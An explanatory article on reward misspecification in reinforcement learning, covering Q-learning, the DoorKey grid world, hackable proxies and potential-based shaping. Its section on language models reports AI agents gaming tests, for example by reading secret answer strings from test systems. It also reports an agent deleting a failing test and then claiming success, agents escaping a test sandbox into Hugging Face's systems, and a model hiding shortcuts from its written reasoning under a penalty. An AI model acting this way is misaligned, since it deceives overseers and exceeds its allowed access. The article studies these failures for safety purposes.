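# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning, and symbolic reward machines as a guard against it

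## How does a reward tell a reinforcement learning agent what to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in some environment. Engineers have applied it to board games, video games, robots and the choice of adverts on websites. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the basic form of the method, nobody shows the agent the right move, so it learns what to do only from the reward. A designer who wants a certain behaviour therefore has to write a reward that gives that behaviour a higher total than any other.

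Rewards are easy to specify badly, and an agent given a bad one can learn behaviour that the designer never intended, or learn the intended behaviour very slowly. One proposed remedy is the reward machine, a finite-state machine that gives reward according to the stage a task has reached. Symbolic reward machines extend reward machines with logical conditions. Both build on the standard theory of reinforcement learning, which needs only a few definitions.

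### States, actions and returns

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a set of transition probabilities and a discount factor. A state describes the environment at one moment, for example where a robot stands and which doors are open. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the reward function returns a number r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

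A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In each state, it assigns every action a probability. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. In many tasks, an attempt ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time, and the environment then resets so the agent can try again. Each such attempt is called an episode.

To compare trajectories, the theory adds up the rewards along each one. The sum is the return, and later rewards usually count for less in it. With a discount factor gamma (γ) between 0 and 1, the return is

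G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. A reward of 1 on the 20th step has gone through 19 rounds of discounting. At gamma 0.99 it is therefore worth 0.99¹⁹ at the start, or about 0.83. The same reward on the 200th step is worth about 0.14. At gamma 0.9 the decline is much steeper, and a reward on the 20th step is already down to 0.14.

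Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. It also favours reaching rewards sooner. Without discounting (gamma = 1), if the only reward is a 1 for finishing, an agent that wanders for 200 steps before it finishes earns as much as one that walks straight there.

Both the environment and the policy can be random, so one policy can produce many trajectories. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the value of a policy as its expected return and orders policies by value. For an ideal learner, a reward function conveys only this ordering. Doubling every reward doubles every return but doesn't change the order, so the best policy stays the same. But attaching a reward to a slightly different event can reverse the order, even if the two versions of the code look almost identical.

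Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that an artificial agent has no built-in way to perceive reward, so someone must program a reward function, even when the agent is a robot in the real world. The function is normally a black box to the agent, which receives the reward for the current step but has no access to the code or to what the programmer intended.

The classical theory also assumes that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current transition. This assumption can fail in tasks with several steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) give the example of an agent that must collect wood before filling a machine with it. In another of their examples, a robot in an office has to visit one room, then a second, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Entering the second room should earn 2 if the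 robot has already been to the first, and nothing otherwise. The robot's position does not show whether it has been there, so either the reward function needs some record of the past, or the designer has to add that record to the state.

### Q-learning

An agent that knew the transition probabilities and the reward function could in principle calculate the best policy. Researchers usually assume that it knows neither and has to learn from experience. Q-learning is one of the oldest and simplest ways to do this, and much of the work on reward machines builds on it.

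The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of a state and an action. The entry estimates the return that the agent would get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. All entries start at some arbitrary value, often zero. After each step, the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The symbols have the following meanings:

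- s is the state the agent was in, and a is the action it took there.
- r is the reward it then received, and s′ is the state it landed in.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for the new state, over all the actions a′ that the agent could take next. If the episode has ended, this term is zero.
- γ is the discount factor.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

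The expression in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate and the old one in the table. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three tiles, A, B and C, with a goal at the end. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. Let the learning rate alpha be 0.5 and the discount factor gamma be 0.99, and let every table entry start at zero. On the first successful run, the steps from A to B and from B to C change nothing, because the reward is zero and the table holds only zeros for the next tile. The last step raises the entry for moving forward from C to 0.5. On the second run, the entry for B rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.25, and the entry for C rises to 0.75. The entry for A starts to rise only on the third run. Over many runs, the three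 entries approach 0.98, 0.99 and 1. Value starts to spread backwards from the reward only after the agent first reaches the goal, and in this example it spreads by one tile per run.

The agent also has to decide how to act while the table's entries are still inaccurate. A common choice is the epsilon-greedy policy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. Without some randomness, the agent might settle on the first action that worked and never find a better one.

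According to Krug and Neider, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace (its sum over time must be infinite, while the sum of its squares stays finite). Two limits of this result matter for reward design. The policy is optimal for the reward that someone programmed, even if that reward doesn't match what the person intended. Convergence is also guaranteed only in the limit, so the result doesn't establish how many millions of steps a given task will take.

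A table is impractical for large problems, so researchers replace it with a neural network that estimates the entries. The best-known version is the Deep Q-Network (DQN). Toro Icarte and colleagues note that, unlike the table-based method, DQN is not guaranteed to converge.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from experience that a different policy generated. McGill University's *Lecture 12* (2026), a set of course slides, distinguishes the target policy, which the agent is learning about, from the behaviour policy, which picks the actions. Q-learning separates the two through the "max" in its update. The agent gives the new state the value of the best action available there, even if it then takes a random one.

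The slides illustrate the difference with a grid on which the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. With epsilon at 0.1, Q-learning learns the correct values for the route along the edge, but the agent occasionally falls off because one action in ten is random. Sarsa, a related method, is on-policy, so its update uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. It learns a longer, safer route and collects more reward during training. If epsilon gradually decreases to zero, both methods eventually learn the shortest route.

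Off-policy methods can learn from old transitions, or from another agent's, as long as the next state and reward in each transition are correct. The faster learning methods for reward machines depend on this.

### The DoorKey task

Many experiments on reward machines use small grid worlds. DoorKey, the first example here, comes from MiniGrid, a free library of such worlds. In *Minigrid & Miniworld*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) describe each world as a grid of tiles, where each tile is either empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. By default, the effects of actions are not random.

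In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal tile. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* documentation page lists four versions, from 5×5 tiles to 16×16. The agent needs five of its seven actions for the task: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object, and toggle, which opens the door. The other two are dropping an object and declaring the task done.

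The agent sees only 7×7 tiles of the grid at a time, with a code for the object on each tile, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. It also receives the direction it is facing and a one-sentence statement of the mission. In the largest version, the view covers at most 49 of 256 tiles, and walls and closed doors can hide some of those. Strictly speaking, this makes DoorKey a partially observable MDP, since two different states can look the same to the agent. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) uses DoorKey as the easiest of three test tasks. In its experiments, the positions of the objects and the door change from one instance to the next, so memorising one route does not help the agent.

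The default reward is zero on every step except the one that reaches the goal. On that step the agent receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps). A quick success therefore earns close to 1, a success halfway through the time limit earns 0.55, and a success at the last moment earns 0.1. Running out of time earns nothing. (Even this simple formula is not quite Markovian from the agent's side, because the step count does not appear in what it observes.)

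A reward that is zero almost everywhere, like this one, is called sparse. The Farama Foundation says DoorKey is difficult for classical methods because its reward is sparse. The task has three stages, and the agent is rewarded only for completing the last. An agent that finds the key and opens the door but then runs out of time gets zero, the same as an agent that spent the episode turning in circles.

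### True reward and proxy reward

The literature distinguishes the true reward, which ranks behaviour as the designer wants it ranked, from the proxy reward, which the designer programs.

Designers usually have practical reasons for choosing a proxy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observe that real tasks involve many aims, often in conflict, and that designers fall back on something easier to measure or optimise than the true reward. Their example is a recommender system that should serve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers use clicks or watch-time instead. According to Pan and colleagues, this led YouTube to overweight watch-time at the expense of user satisfaction.

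A proxy reward can leave things out and still do little harm, as long as the omission doesn't reverse the ranking of two things the agent could do. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen never ranks a worse plan above a better one. It does score some unequal plans the same, so the kitchen may stay dirty. A proxy that rewards only the attic can rank a worse plan higher. It gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the true rewards are 1 and 2.

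The first of two failures called reward misspecification is a reversed ranking, in which the programmed reward favours the wrong behaviour, so an agent that learns well will pick up that behaviour. When the agent gets a high proxy reward for behaviour that scores badly under the true reward, researchers call this reward hacking.

In the second failure, the best policy under the programmed reward is the right one, but the agent needs an enormous number of attempts to find it. DoorKey's default reward is an example. It ranks behaviour correctly, giving the highest score to the agent that fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the goal with the least delay. But learning from it has poor sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs many interactions with the environment to reach a given level of performance. Pan and colleagues reserve the word "misspecification" for proxies that depart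 from the true reward, and by the standard of Skalse and colleagues, a sparse reward that matches the true one has no fault. Zhou and Li use the word for both failures, which is practical because the obvious cure for slow learning tends to cause the wrong behaviour. A designer can add rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, so that the agent has something to learn from long before it first reaches the goal. But the agent can collect each of these rewards without ever reaching the goal, and if the reward for one stage is too large, the agent may keep repeating that stage.

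## What undesired behaviour follows from a misspecified reward?

### A door worth more than the goal

In a grid world such as DoorKey, a designer might try to speed up learning by giving the agent a reward of 0.1 each time it opens a door. Finishing the task still earns 1 and ends the episode. For simplicity, suppose the reward for finishing does not shrink with time, the discount factor gamma is 0.99, and the episode has no time limit.

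An agent that walks straight to the goal and arrives on step 20 earns about 0.83 for finishing, plus at most 0.1 for the door it opens on the way. Another agent stops at the door and opens and closes it forever. It earns 0.1 on every second step, so from the first opening onwards its return is

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.99⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0

The second agent never finishes, yet its return is more than five times as high. Q-learning would probably find this loop early, because an untrained agent reaches the door by chance long before it first reaches the goal. This is not a failure of learning, since the loop is the better policy under this reward.

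Some obvious repairs don't help much. With a time limit of 100 steps, fifty openings are still worth about 3.2. Changing gamma doesn't help either. At 0.9 the loop is worth 0.53 and finishing is worth 0.14, and at 0.999 they are worth 50 and 0.98. A smaller door reward does work, but it has to drop to about 0.016 at gamma 0.99 and about 0.002 at 0.999, which gives the agent a much weaker hint.

A penalty of 0.1 for closing the door works better. Each cycle now leaves 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.001, because the penalty comes one step after the reward and so counts for slightly less. Repeated forever, that is worth about 0.05 in all, and finishing wins easily. The agent doesn't gain by adding a few cycles before it finishes, either. Once the door is open, closing it costs 0.1 at once and reopening it brings back only 0.099. (Potential-based shaping is a general method for adding rewards that cancel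 in this way, and a counter that pays for only the first opening is another remedy.)

Designers often choose rewards by trial and error. They guess some values, train an agent, watch it and patch whatever looks wrong. If an agent rewarded for opening a door learns to open and close it repeatedly, the fault is easy to spot because the behaviour looks absurd. The mistake is still a natural one, because the designer gave a modest reward to a single event, while the agent's return depends on the total over a whole trajectory. Modest rewards add up to a large return if the agent can collect them without limit. A patch also fixes only the loop that this particular agent happened to find. If picking up the key earns a reward too, the agent may start repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it once the door no longer pays off.

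Real agents have behaved similarly. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Pan and colleagues list three Atari games (Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist) in which an agent kept repeating a poor route that gave a small reward each time round. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to run away endlessly because the designers had set no penalty for leaving the play area. Other cases involve no loop. A robot meant to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and so got undeserved reward from the learned model that scored it.

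### How rare is a safe proxy?

Skalse and colleagues give a formal test for whether a proxy can mislead in this way. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the value of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies and a given environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Let R₁ be the proxy reward and R₂ the true reward. The pair is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. Otherwise it is unhackable. In the door example, π finishes and π′ loops. A tie doesn't count as a reversal, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same value when their true values differ.

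Their main theorem uses two more terms. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value under it. Two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order. The theorem applies to any finite environment, whatever its transition probabilities, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial on it, they are equivalent on it.

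Roughly, an open set is one where you can nudge the action probabilities of any policy a little, in any direction, and still be inside the set. The set of all policies that choose actions by the current state alone contains an open set. For that set, then, a proxy that can never mislead either orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards makes no distinctions at all. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility. The theorem itself allows for both, as it must, because doubling every reward produces an unhackable proxy.)

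The result follows from the arithmetic of a policy's value. For each state and action, count how often the policy takes that action in that state, and discount later visits by gamma as usual. Multiply each count by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the discounted visit count. The rewards act as fixed weights on the counts, so the value is linear in them.

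In the door example without the penalty, a policy's true and proxy values depend on only two counts, the discounted number of door openings, x, and the discounted count of finishing, y. The designer cares only about finishing, so the true value is y, while the proxy value is y + 0.1x. If we plot each policy as a point on a map, with x increasing to the east and y to the north, the true value rises fastest due north and the proxy value rises fastest slightly east of north. Because these directions differ, the proxy value rises while the true value falls in a narrow band of directions just south of due east.

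A small change of policy can raise the proxy value while lowering the true value. Suppose a policy opens the door on its first step and has a finishing count of 0.80, which gives a proxy value of 0.90. If the agent closes and opens the door once more, it finishes two steps later. The opening count rises from 1 to 1.98, and the finishing count falls from 0.80 to about 0.78. The proxy value therefore rises to 0.98, although the true value has fallen.

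A smaller door reward narrows the band but does not remove it. The band disappears only if the two directions coincide, which makes the rewards equivalent, or if one reward has no direction because all policies score the same under it. The same argument holds with thousands of states, where the map has thousands of dimensions. If the agent can vary its policy a little in every direction, some of those variations fall inside the band.

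In the cleaning robot example from the previous section, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can, one option is to clean only the attic, and only half the time, which is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

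Without randomness, safe proxies exist, but they can be hard to find. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which differ in their visit counts, every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, 2 to 1, although their true value is lower, 2.5 to 3.

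The theorem still applies if we consider only the good policies that a competent agent should end up with, because the set of policies whose value is within some small margin of the best also contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies does too.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if the loss is tiny or no learner would ever come across those two policies. A policy with a low proxy value and a high true value also counts against the proxy. They give the example of a dishwashing agent solving climate change, which it is very unlikely to do while learning its job. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem is good evidence that a designer can't expect a perfect proxy, and that safety also requires limiting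 the available policies or how hard the agent optimises. It doesn't estimate how often a proxy does harm, or how much.

### Nine proxies in four environments

Pan and colleagues had started on those questions in 2022. Skalse and colleagues describe the work as the first they know of, among peer-reviewed papers, to focus specifically on reward hacking. It used four simulated environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among others that follow a model of human driving.
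- In a model of the COVID-19 epidemic, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent tightens or loosens social-distancing rules.
- In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments, trained agents on each one and scored the results by the true reward. They sorted the faults into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration, which wastes fuel, too lightly. A proxy with an ontological fault uses the wrong quantity to capture an aim, such as the average speed of cars instead of the average commute time. A proxy with a scope fault measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city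 that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

| Environment | Type of fault | The proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
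| Traffic | Scope | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Ontological | Uses medical risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

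The main experiments varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour at some network size.

The clearest of the four involves cars merging onto a highway from a side road. The designer wants short commutes, and the proxy rewards a high average speed. With a small network, the proxy works roughly as intended, and the agent's car merges, slightly slowing the traffic behind it. An agent with a larger network earns a higher reward by stopping its car on the side road and never merging. The average speed rises because the far more numerous cars already on the highway no longer have to slow down. But the average commute gets much longer, because the people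 in the stopped car never arrive.

In the epidemic model, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. It did very well under the proxy reward, which ignores politics, but scored worse under the true reward, which accounts for the possibility that people will resent strict rules when few of them are visibly ill.

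Pan and colleagues measured how these proxies correlated with their true rewards over 30 runs of a policy. Only the highway proxy based on speed had a negative correlation. In other cases the agent hacked the proxy even though the correlation was clearly positive. A proxy can therefore be hacked even if good runs score well on it in a sample of ordinary behaviour, because the correlation describes only that sample and training moves the agent away from it.

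The result of five in nine doesn't establish a general rate, because Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to study misspecification and nine is a small number. The true rewards are also open to dispute. In the diabetes case, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the safer treatment cost more overall, so it counted as a failure, though plenty of patients would prefer it. Network size is also only one way to make an agent stronger. On the misweighted Riverraid proxy, for instance, longer training did lower the true reward, after an early period in which the proxy and true rewards rose together.

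What I'd call the most worrying finding is the suddenness.

A designer who tests increasingly large agents may see steady improvement and then, at the next size, a car that does not merge. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave a detector one trusted policy and had it flag policies whose actions differed too much from the trusted one's. Each of the detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

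Later work has tried to make the agent more cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree about an action, or when human ratings of it vary. In tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, the method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with standard methods. The human ratings came from three simulated annotators, though, and the method assumes that the reward is most wrong where the uncertainty is greatest. That assumption fails in the door example. Every annotator may agree that opening a door deserves 0.1, and after a thousand openings the value estimates will agree as well, so the method would not discount the reward even though it is wrong.

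### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models, including agents that write code and run programs. They often score this work with automated tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for doing the job, and an agent that can edit files or search the internet has many ways to pass without doing it.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. In tasks of this kind, an agent proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a secret string. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. All but one of the models cheated at least once. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the secret string from the testing system's files.

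Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and, in a stricter version, listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The instructions left the faulty test in place, but the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more often when given instructions. The cheating also relied less on web searches and more on probing the testing system.

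Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in total. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Cheating also carried over to new problems. On a fresh task with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none.

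Kouremetis and Vaid tested models that had already been trained, whereas Pan and colleagues trained agents on a faulty reward and watched the behaviour emerge. The "reward" in Kouremetis and Vaid's experiments is therefore the test that the model has to pass. Training on similar tests is a plausible source of the behaviour, but neither experiment establishes it.

In everyday use, serious cases seem to be much rarer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted a failing test that it had not managed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The difference may be partly because ordinary users mostly don't set tasks with a secret string to steal.

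Newer measurements also complicate the link between capability and hacking. Pan and colleagues expected hacking to increase with more powerful agents unless someone took countermeasures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its November 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario it describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

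So a more capable model doesn't necessarily cheat more. The most likely reason is that some developers train against cheating more effectively than others, although the tracker doesn't isolate the cause. A model that rarely cheats on average may still cheat in a particular setting. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

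Training a model not to cheat requires its own reward, which a developer can also misspecify. Google disclosed an example in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check for cheating. In one small training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning.

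Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a great improvement, but the features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks in which the model didn't mention the shortcut rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks as a whole also rose by about 26%, the number in which it didn't mention the shortcut roughly quadrupled.

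The run was small and did not feed into any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. The cause is fairly clear, however, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning.

The penalty for closing a door works because the agent can't repeat the loop without closing it. In Google's run, the model could keep taking shortcuts and avoid the penalty on its reasoning by no longer writing about them.

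## Why can a reward with the right optimum still be slow to learn from?

### The wait for the first reward

Suppose an agent must complete four steps in order and gets a reward only after the last one. While it acts at random, it completes each step with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so it finishes the task with probability 0.1⁴, or about once in 10,000 episodes.

If the agent instead gets a reward for each step, it needs about 10 episodes to complete the first step by chance. Suppose it learns a step from a single success and never fails at it again. Each of the other three steps then takes about 10 more episodes, so the whole task takes about 40.

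It is generous to assume that an agent learns a step from a single success, but this assumption also helps the agent with only a final reward. As in the corridor example, that agent learns the last step first. Its second success comes after about 1,000 more episodes, its third after another 100 and its fourth after another 10, for a total of 11,110 including the 10,000 before its first success. If each step took 20 successes to learn, both agents' totals would be roughly 20 times higher. In either case, the agent with only a final reward is waiting for its early successes for about nine-tenths of its episodes, and has almost nothing to learn from during that time.

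The gap depends on the task's length and difficulty. With eight steps, the agent needs about 100 million episodes to earn its first reward, while learning step by step takes 80. If the agent completes each step half the time, it earns its first reward on a four-step task after about 16 episodes, and the sparse reward does little harm.

Learning from a sparse reward in DoorKey can become much harder as the grid grows. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on the task for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a common method that trains a neural network to choose actions directly. With only the default sparse reward, the agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on the 5×5 grid and 2.3% of the time on the 8×8 grid. After a language model wrote extra rewards and revised them based on short test runs, success on the 8×8 grid rose to 97.6%.

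Sparse reward would slow learning even if the agent could try everything. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method that updates the value of every state in each sweep, so exploration plays no part. With only a final reward, the number of sweeps needed equals the number of steps from the start to the goal. If the task has stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order and can't repeat, a reward at each stage cuts this to the number of steps in the longest gap between two rewards. In one small grid, the number of sweeps fell from eight to three.

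### Rewards for progress

Adding intermediate rewards can speed up learning considerably. Zhai and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent to play Pacman, with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. After 1,000 episodes it won 0.6% of its games. With an extra reward of 1 for each food pellet, it won 78.0%. But when they also gave it a reward of 1 for every move it survived, its win rate dropped to 2.5%, because the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating.

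*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case of this kind, in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, according to a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it collected reward while getting closer to the goal and lost nothing while getting further away.

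The same mistake has the same effect in a grid world. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave agents a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. An agent can go back and forth between two neighbouring tiles in six actions, including turns, and over many repeats the bonuses add up to about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

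Giving each bonus only once prevents endless loops, but it can still change which route is best. Zhai and colleagues built a maze with several routes to the goal and gave a reward of 2 for each key picked up or door opened, once per episode. When the goal was worth 10, Q-learning converged to a 24-step route that collected six of these rewards, although a 12-step route was available. When the goal was worth 1,000, the average route was close to the shortest.

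### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these problems. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

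Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a line, without discounting. Every move has a reward of −1, and a naive designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 by going forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. If the 3 comes from a potential instead, moving back also subtracts 3. The move back then earns −4, and the two moves together earn −2, the same as without shaping.

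The general proof takes only a few lines. For any trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up, with discounting, to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way (mathematicians call such a sum telescoping), which leaves

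γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from that start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the shaped and original rewards are equivalent, so the pair is unhackable. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if gamma is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

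Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the designer doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities and rewards.

The condition on the last state is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two states that end the episode, where entering one earns nothing and entering the other earns 100. If the designer gives the worthless state a potential of 1,000, the good one 10 and the state before them zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the worthless state and 100 + 10γ for the good one. The agent then prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the good state the better choice again. Grześ adds that the same rule applies to whatever state the agent is in when a time limit ends the episode.

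In the door example, the designer could give every state a potential of 0.1 while the door is open and zero while it is closed, with zero at the goal. At gamma 0.99, opening the door earns a reward of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. Closing it on the next step gives a reward of −0.1, which discounting reduces to −0.099. The two cancel exactly, whereas the hand-made penalty in the previous section left a small net reward on each cycle. Each cycle also lowers the agent's return by delaying the goal by two steps.

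An agent that opens the door once and walks on also loses the 0.099 bonus. Shaping subtracts 0.001 for each step the agent takes with the door open and 0.1 when it reaches the goal, and with discounting these penalties cancel the bonus. Shaping can still help because the agent gets the bonus early, before the penalties.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the programmed reward, even if that policy is the wrong one. If the original reward gives 0.1 for every opening, the endless loop remains the best policy after shaping, and a good potential might help the agent find it sooner.

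The theorem also doesn't identify a potential that speeds up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose Q-table starts from the potentials. A potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and its usefulness depends on how good the guess is.

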